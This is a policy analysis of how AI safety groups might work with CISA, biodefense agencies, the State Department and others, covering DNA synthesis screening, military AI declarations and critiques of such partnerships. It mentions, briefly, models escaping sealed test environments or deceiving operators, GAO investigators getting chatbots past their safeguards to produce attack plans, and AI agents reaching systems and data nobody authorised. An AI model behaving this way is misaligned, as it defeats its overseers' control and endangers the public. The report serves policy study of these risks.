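CISA's staff know networks and software, but few are likely to have studied models that deceive their operators. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration for more rigorous testing of whether models can escape the sealed environments that developers test them in (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). CISA could help with the sealed environment, a familiar kind of security problem, but it would need outside researchers to explain why a model might try to escape or how it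 might persuade a person to let it out.

The most practical request is probably for CISA to issue another directive, this one ordering civilian agencies to record what their AI agents do, restrict which systems the agents can reach, and report any that get around the restrictions. AI companies that wanted to keep those customers would have to make the records available. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said his staff had discussed the three-day deadline with a few agencies before imposing it on the rest. A safety group could offer to help with a similar trial of the rules for AI agents, which would need two or three willing agencies and few of CISA's remaining employees.

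## Homeland security and health offices working on biological threats

Officials who work on biological threats already know why a chatbot that helps make a weapon would be dangerous. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to senators and journalists, and five people died. Covid-19 has since killed more than a million Americans. With these officials, a safety group can skip most of the argument about whether the danger is real and discuss what to do about it. CISA's staff, by contrast, might need an outside researcher to explain why a model would deceive its operators.

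The remedies also suit a group that is unsure of its predictions. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling medicines help whether a disease is released by a terrorist who used a chatbot, escapes from a laboratory or spreads from animals. None of them requires a lead over China. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) build a strategy on such measures, because an attacker has less reason to release a disease that the country can quickly contain.

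### The offices and their present state

Until 2026 the obvious place to start in the Department of Homeland Security was its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. In 2024 the office wrote the department's report on how AI might help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. But its political support was weak. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023) reported that its authorization was due to expire in December 2023, and Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal.

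Congress agreed in the 2026 spending law to break up the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reports that the border agency got the radiation detectors and the emergency management agency got the training staff. A civil service coordinator now oversees work that an assistant secretary used to lead. Coyle thinks some of the moves make sense but expects the work to lose a good deal of influence. The department's chief medical officer had already left the office to run a separate Office of Health Security.

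Among the agencies working on biological threats, the Department of Health and Human Services has most of the doctors and money. Its preparedness office, ASPR, manages the national stockpile of medicines and pays companies to develop new ones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) watches for outbreaks and, with the Agriculture Department, licenses laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biomedical research.

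In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000 and fold ASPR into the CDC, although ASPR has kept its own name and website. That August the department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Companies can adapt these vaccines to a new virus faster than most other kinds, so the cuts weakened the remedy that would matter most if someone released a disease that nobody had planned for.

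### Who checks an order for DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA online. The companies that make it can use software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee looks into who the customer is and what the DNA is for, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a legitimate reason to want it. The company can then fill the order, ask for more evidence, refuse, or call the FBI. ASPR's guidance, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also asks resellers to verify their customers and keep records.

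Screening of synthetic DNA orders started as a private effort. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that companies began developing screening software in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Many large suppliers still screen voluntarily, but screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut the others. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites tests in which several American companies shipped pieces of tightly controlled viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

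A small calculation shows why partial coverage disappoints. Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90 percent to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. If the 90 percent refers to companies that screen, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Someone who tried three suppliers would get at least one order through with probability

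$$1 - 0.72^3 \approx 0.63.$$

If the first company to catch him reported him and the FBI stopped him, his chance of success would fall to 0.28. Prompt reporting may therefore help more than raising coverage by another few percent. The calculation also assumes that he does not know which companies skip the checks, and Sentinel Bio wants policies that keep him from finding out.

### The November 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

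In 2024 the Biden administration made DNA screening a condition of federal research money. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, run orders through software that NIST has tested, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must block jobs that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

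A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. University administrators never had a reason to check purchases under voluntary guidance, and these penalties should give them one. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The US policy on synthetic DNA screening does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, called the policy a worthwhile start but thought its minimum order length left a way around the checks, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that, for benchtop DNA synthesis machines already in use, the policy only encourages manufacturers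 to take them back. NIST has also warned that current screening tools could miss dangerous sequences designed by AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

Only Congress can cover every buyer, and three bills were pending in late 2026:

- S. 3741, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would have the Commerce Department write mandatory screening rules.
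- H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill introduced on August 31, also concerns the security of DNA sales. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* shows it still in committee.
- H.R. 3029 would support NIST's work on standards. It went from the House to the Senate in July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

All three bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the first two and pass the combined bill early in the new Congress.

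Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking for it, along with leaders of companies that make DNA. The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, which is easier than asking for rules on themselves. The DNA companies' support is more impressive, although those that already screen would gain from a rule that made their cheaper competitors do it too. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) praises the Cotton bill for starting to fix the lack of clear oversight of biological risks.

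Race language has reached this field as well. The full title of the House Science Committee's September hearing, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026), refers to securing American leadership in "a Global Race". Screening is hard to turn into a race, though, and may even spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep their American customers.

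### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The experiment ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and the researchers grading the work did not know who had used AI.

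Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of AI fell over the weeks.

The trial is less reassuring than its headline figures suggest. It is good evidence against a very large effect from AI but fairly weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculated that the trial therefore had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. People with AI also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all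 the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The study also tested old models. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Those models often made mistakes on the task that required the most specific knowledge, and newer ones probably make fewer. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find without attracting attention.

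### Later assessments and the GAO test

Companies have become more worried since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching the lower of its two biological and chemical risk thresholds, which concerns known kinds of weapon. In November Anthropic judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Zvi agreed but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic also reported in September that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, though it did not claim they meant harm.

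Experts who test AI models can find them alarming. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, "went cold" one evening in 2025 when the product gave him instructions for planning a massacre.

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which reached the press in November, tested whether chatbots would help plan non-biological attacks. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators tested the four most popular chatbots, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, asking two for help with a car bomb and the other two for help with an attack on the power grid. Each chatbot's safeguards triggered, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and had a plan from each in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance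 and interviews with experts. GAO did not compare the results with what the investigators could have found through an ordinary search engine.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps in an attack. An attacker would have to get past a model's safeguards, obtain correct advice and then carry it out by hand. GAO tested the safeguards. Relman judged the advice, but he knew which questions to ask and how to recognize a good answer, and a novice might not. Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off and tested whether beginners could do the work. A chatbot could fail GAO's test and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory, yet be quite dangerous in the hands of someone with a biology degree.

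The government could settle some of this by paying for a larger trial with current models and participants who have some training. NIH or ASPR would be a natural sponsor. The funders of the 2025 trial, who included Sentinel Bio and the industry's Frontier Model Forum, had no authority over its design, but a skeptical official might still prefer a trial without industry money. CAISI could make sure the larger trial used the newest models.

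### Money, attention and dangerous knowledge

Officials get little credit for preventing an outbreak, and an unused stockpile looks like waste, so Congress tends to spend after a disaster and lose interest later. HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* recounts a Los Angeles Times report from Trump's first term that Homeland Security had cut back several programs created after the 2001 attacks. Fear of AI is now bringing back the money and attention, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. This gives a safety group a good opening, but it should try to get its remedy into a statute or a multiyear contract before officials lose interest again.

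NIST has to write the screening standards, test the software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts the money will come in time. It is also unclear who is in charge. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no single law on biological safety and security. The main rules with legal penalties cover only specific agents and toxins, and much of the rest depends on guidance and self-regulation.

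Some defensive research also creates the danger it is meant to prevent. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Whether or not Ivins mailed the letters, a laboratory studying a weapon gives its staff knowledge and materials that few other people have.

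In July 2026 the White House issued a policy to stop the riskiest life sciences research. Jay Bhattacharya, who directs NIH, wrote that some categories were "too risky to pursue", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy covers laboratory work that follows from a computer design, but mostly does not prohibit the design work. Someone could therefore build an AI system that designs pathogens and stay within the rules, as long as nobody made the pathogens. NIH is in an awkward position because it funds research and must also help decide which research is too dangerous.

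Detailed results from AI tests can also help attackers. Biodefense officials have long experience with documents that carry this risk and could help AI testers decide what to publish, though they will usually prefer to publish less.

### Does any of this help with loss of control?

Biodefense work mostly does not address the risk of losing control of an AI system. A biodefense official has no reason to look inside an AI company's data center, and the November policy imposes duties on people who sell or buy DNA but not on AI developers. Stockpiles and outbreak monitoring would help if a model that had escaped its operators used a disease as a weapon, but only after people had started getting sick. A group whose main worry is loss of control should treat them as an inexpensive precaution.

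Political support for work on biological threats may carry over better to loss of control. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for AI legislation lists both as risks, and would require developers to test for both, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Senators who would never vote for a bill about loss of control might vote for a bioweapons bill that also required loss-of-control tests. But passing a DNA screening law with AI companies' support could also reduce interest in further AI legislation, because some members of Congress may feel that they have dealt with AI.

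Screening DNA orders can guard against one kind of loss of control over AI if NIST writes the standards well. An AI agent trying to make a pathogen would have to buy the DNA or persuade a person to buy it. NIST has not yet written the rules for verifying customers, and it could require suppliers to identify a person accountable for any order an agent places.

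## The State Department and rules for military AI

The State Department is normally responsible for persuading foreign governments to limit their armies' use of AI. Persuasion is necessary because armies have no commercial reason to accept limits, whereas foreign companies may start screening DNA orders just to keep their American customers.

Diplomats may be the only national security officials whose success depends on another government's agreement. A general or a spy chief can succeed by gaining a lead over China, but a negotiator who gets no agreement has failed, however far ahead the country is, and so has less reason to want a race. An agreement that both sides trust also lowers each side's estimate of the chance that the other will rush ahead. Better testing inside the Pentagon does little to lower China's estimate, because Beijing cannot see it.

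This argument applies more to career negotiators than to the people they work for. As under secretary for arms control and international security, DiNanno (2026) told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that agreements must be "verifiable and enforceable". He also promised to "reassess our participation in any agreement that constrains the United States". Almost any serious arms control agreement constrains the United States, because the other side accepts limits in return for American ones.

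### The arms control bureaus since 2025

The United States had an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1961 until 1999, when the Clinton administration folded it into the State Department, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio combined the work of two bureaus in a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. Its staff negotiate over nuclear weapons, support the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and try to keep weapons technology from spreading. DiNanno also took over the counterterrorism and anti-drug bureaus and kept the one that handles arms sales.

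A new Bureau of Emerging Threats deals with hostile uses of AI, along with threats in cyberspace, in outer space and under the sea. DiNanno describes its AI work as promoting American AI security as the world's "gold standard" and punishing adversaries who misuse AI. Neither task would cover a model that evaded its American developer's control, even though the bureau looks like the natural place to bring a concern about AI safety.

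Two former State Department officials, Schwartz and Wier (2025), saw some good in the plan. *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* argued that an under secretary with more programs would have more to offer foreign governments and a stronger voice at home. The old office had been weak. Its front office was the smallest of any under secretary's, the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger, and presidents of both parties gave important negotiations to special envoys instead. But Schwartz and Wier thought staff and money would matter much more than the merger.

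Almost $9 billion of DiNanno's combined $9.1 billion budget is foreign assistance, which pays for things like helicopters to destroy coca fields. The department laid off more than 1,300 people the month it reorganized.

### The Political Declaration

The main American attempt at rules for military AI is the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The department proposed it in February 2023 and launched a revised version that November with 45 other states. It is a public promise, not a treaty, and contains ten measures. In plain words, the main ones are:

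- Senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, including weapons.
- Governments check that each system complies with the laws of war.
- Each system has a defined purpose, and engineers test it for that purpose throughout its life.
- Defense staff can audit the data and methods behind it.
- Operators learn its limits, so that they don't trust it automatically.
- The military can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

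Someone worried about loss of control would want much the same list. The Declaration is also broader than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It covers all military AI, which would include a hacking agent.

The political declaration has no inspections, required reports or penalties. It says states should take "appropriate measures", according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, but each government decides for itself what is appropriate and whether it has complied. The February draft called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version does not.

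By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration. That month the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries, who planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Britain, France, Japan and South Korea had joined. Wang of the South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent", and Russia was absent too. The Declaration may help allied armies avoid accidents, but it mostly restrains countries that the United States is not competing with.

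The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the Declaration, but has shown little interest in it. The American delegation's *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) told the UN that the United States set the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", but did not mention the Declaration. DiNanno did not mention it in his testimony either. When Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office, the other endorsing states had no procedure for asking how the cut fitted the Declaration's promise of rigorous testing.

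### Summits and UN votes

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. The table compares their results with the Declaration and with what the United States and China have agreed directly with each other. None of these texts provides for inspections.

| Text | Supporters | United States | China | Human control over nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
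| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No | Only in the first draft |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, December 2025 | 118 | Against | Abstained | Yes |
| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |
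| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Not by name |

Only about a third of the 85 states at A Coruña signed at the summit. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, adds that the summits had lost momentum because of a long delay and that Europeans worried about an American annexation of Greenland. More states signed later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan.

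Those three nuclear-armed states could sign easily because the text does not mention nuclear launch decisions. An expert commission set up through the summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control over these decisions. RSIS thinks the omission was predictable, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

China's reasons for staying out are unclear. The American reasons are probably similar to those in the United States' *Explanation of vote* from the 2025 UN session, where the delegation opposed a resolution on military AI. The delegation said that Washington would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and that the resolution could lead to centralized control over American "warfighters". It also welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN. But the A Coruña summit was outside the UN, so the administration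 seems to dislike large multilateral texts even when they are negotiated elsewhere.

The General Assembly adopted that resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States had voted for a similar one a year earlier. The nuclear resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia had already opposed both texts in committee.

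### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said so before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI, but called the principle "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The two leaders reached this agreement while still disagreeing about chip controls.

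The sentence covers only the decision itself. If an AI system that analyzes warning data wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond would still count as being in control. The UN resolution also called for human control over the "command, control and communications systems", which may be partly why the nuclear powers disliked it.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments published almost identical sentences, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "Super Intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods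 for testing advanced models before release. Of the measures under discussion, that exchange is the closest to what AI safety researchers want.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two different ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would seem to rule out ship defenses that fire at incoming missiles on their own. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every later decision to drones.

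The word "involved" is also weak. It could describe an officer who has only 18 seconds to judge each target because an AI system proposes 200 an hour. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Bessent said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, and in November he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Both leaders seem willing to make small agreements without slowing AI development.

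### Limits of the State Department as a partner

Treasury Secretary Bessent, not a diplomat, has been the public face of these talks. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) describes him handling AI and trade together before the September summit. This is the old pattern that Schwartz and Wier described, in which a president gives an important negotiation to someone outside the arms control offices. A group that persuaded everyone in those offices might still have no influence on the most important negotiation.

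The department also has few people who understand how AI systems work, and compliance with rules on military AI is unusually hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether a software update has let a drone fire without a human's permission. None of the texts in the table would pass DiNanno's test of being verifiable and enforceable. If he applied it strictly, he would have almost nothing to negotiate about AI until someone invented a way to check compliance, so researchers who work on verification could be very useful to him.

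State licenses arms exports but has no other real power over AI companies, and this weakens even the incident channel. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network without anyone telling it to. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. American officials could send the message only if they knew what had happened, and they would probably depend on the developer to tell them. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would help by requiring the Pentagon's larger AI suppliers to report such behavior.

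Any rule for American weapons also needs the Pentagon's consent. The Pentagon agreed to the Declaration fairly easily because the text mostly repeated its own policies. Hegseth would have to approve any stricter rule, and he has spent the year removing restrictions.

Congress could make the arms control offices a little harder to ignore. Representative Keith Self's bill, *H.R. 5247* (2025), would write the under secretary's responsibility for arms control and nonproliferation into statute. A sponsor who reintroduced it in the new Congress could add AI to the under secretary's duties.

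### Writing rules before anyone wants them

Supporters of this work reply that a rule that lacks political support now can gain it later, as the ban on biological weapons did. In 1925 American diplomats helped write the Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and, like the Political Declaration, had no inspections. The Senate would not approve it. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the following year he resubmitted the Protocol to the Senate. The United States joined in 1975, the same year it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which built on the Protocol by banning possession too.

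Although his administration rejects global rules on AI, Trump called at the UN in September 2025 for stronger enforcement of the half-century-old Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no inspectors. DiNanno says his staff are working to make the president's idea of an AI verification system for the treaty a reality "in the very near term".

The same history gives reasons for caution. The Soviet Union joined the Convention and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons program, which nobody had the right to inspect. Nixon also gave up weapons that his advisers thought had little military use, whereas Hegseth thinks AI will decide wars. Interest in limits on military AI is more likely to return because of a frightening accident than because generals lose interest in the technology. After such an accident, officials would want a text quickly and would probably start with one that already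 existed.

Drafting takes little enough work that a small group could do it on the chance that the text will be used, and some of it could be useful immediately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and "human involvement" is still undefined. One page could specify who must approve an attack, what that person must know and how long they must have to decide. Another could list the incidents that should prompt one government to notify the other, including an AI agent getting loose on foreign networks. State's arms control staff know how to write these documents, but Bessent has been leading the talks, so the drafts should go to both.

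## The case against partnering with security agencies

A safety group that writes a page on "human involvement" for the Treasury also lends officials some of its credibility. It cannot withdraw that credibility if officials use the page to defend a weapon the group opposes. Some critics think no partnership with a national security agency is worth this risk. They expect officials to adopt the language of safety, change little, and name the reformers they consulted whenever anyone objects.

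Most arguments against these partnerships come from two 2025 papers, one on safety engineering and one on deregulation, though neither is a case for avoiding every agency. Anthropic's troubles in June 2026 prompted a further argument, that people who warn a government about dangerous AI give it grounds to seize control of the technology.

### Risk limits set before testing

Engineers who design a reactor normally know how safe it has to be before they try to show that it meets that standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this practice to Chauncey Starr, who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim for one in 100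 million. He thought engineers should calculate risks and democratic governments should decide which to accept, and he held this view during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

Engineers in many industries now express such limits as "safety integrity levels". The lowest level allows a safety device to fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and the highest allows up to 0.01 percent. Showing by testing alone that a device meets its limit would take about 30 trials without a failure at the lowest level and 30,000 at the highest, by the same $3/p$ rule that applies to warheads.

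This premise is mostly correct. The American limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation are numerical and have been in place since 1968. But a Pentagon official wrote them weeks after the Greenland crash, a less democratic process than the one Khlaaf and Myers West describe for safety limits in general.

### Safety cases and arms-race claims

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue next that AI companies and safety groups have replaced these methods with looser ones. Their best example is the "safety case". Traditionally this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It shows that the system meets a limit that has already been set. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, they write, the safety case helps to set that limit. Other companies promise that a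 model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

Critics also object to testing a model on general tasks and then using it for war. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify each aircraft design against specific requirements. They say companies and safety groups justify the looser methods by claiming that the United States is in an arms race with China and cannot wait.

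The evidence about companies is good because it comes from their own documents. The charge against safety groups is weaker, because a group that wants longer testing before release is not asking the Pentagon to move faster. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat the fear that models will work around their operators as speculation. That position was easier to defend in April 2025, before OpenAI's agents got into data at the Census Bureau. Traditional methods were designed for devices that break, and they need some addition to handle a system that looks for gaps in its safeguards.

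Still, the choice of "alignment" over "safety" may have mattered. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", and he would have found it harder to sign a memo accepting imperfect safety in weapons. But he had plenty of other reasons to want speed, and nothing in the memo suggests that he got the idea from AI safety researchers.

### Lower standards in military use

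The third premise, that the military then adopts AI at lower standards than it applies to other equipment, has gained support since the paper appeared. Hegseth's cuts to the test office are the clearest evidence. In October 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon AI projects it surveyed, which included target recognition, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that NSPM-11 makes the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars but assigns it no office or funding. They support clearing away old barriers to adoption, so their criticism does not come from opposition to military AI.

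Khlaaf describes military targeting as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026). Small error rates add up in such a chain. If five steps are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all five are right only

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. A human reviewer could catch some of the mistakes, but Khlaaf says people tend to accept what an algorithm recommends.

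The usual reply is that the agencies will use AI whether or not safety advocates are present, and they clearly will. Kane and Chaudhry write that on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir software, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

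Critics can use the same facts, because the company that talks most about safety supplied the model used to help draw up those targets, and outsiders have seen no sign that its involvement raised the standard of testing. Staying away will not stop military AI, as the reply shows, but it doesn't follow that joining makes military AI safer. Whether it does depends on the case. Anthropic's work with NNSA, for example, produced a working safeguard in the form of a nuclear classifier.

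Even if all three premises were true, they would not justify avoiding the Pentagon. Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to keep its established standards, and the people who apply those standards work in places like the test office. One historical case gives their view some support. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung recall the claim after the 1991 Gulf War that a laser-guided bomb could destroy one target with one bomb. It took a government auditor with access to the records, GAO, to establish that each destroyed target had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

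### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

The second paper is about what happens to regulation when people argue for it in the language of national security. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and can tidy up afterward. He thinks it rests on three false assumptions:

- A lead gained by moving fast will last.
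- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Getting there first without safeguards makes a country safer.

He disputes the first with results from a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power. He disputes the second by citing the Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He adds that China held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months for a security assessment. He responds to the third by arguing that rivals soon acquire whatever a hasty developer releases, so the country that hurried faces the same dangerous capabilities with fewer safeguards.

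Some of this evidence is weak. A gap in users' votes is a poor measure of how many months one country is behind another. Abiri's source also describes a leak of the original LLaMA's weights in March 2023, not of Llama 3's within days, as he writes, and Meta published Llama 3 openly. The drug example is better, though reviews got faster partly because Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. A testing body with CAISI's resources would not achieve the same speedup.

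His account of how companies talk matters more for choosing partners. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" from AI and told them that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. In a 2025 submission to the White House, the company asked the government to improve its testing of powerful models and also to "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". A politician can easily repeat the points about adversaries and barriers and forget the request for testing.

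Events in 2026 partly supported Abiri's argument. Trump cited the US lead over China when he postponed even a voluntary review system in May, but by mid-June his administration had taken Anthropic's models off the market, which critics called licensing by another name, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). So security arguments did lead to government control over AI, but without public rules.

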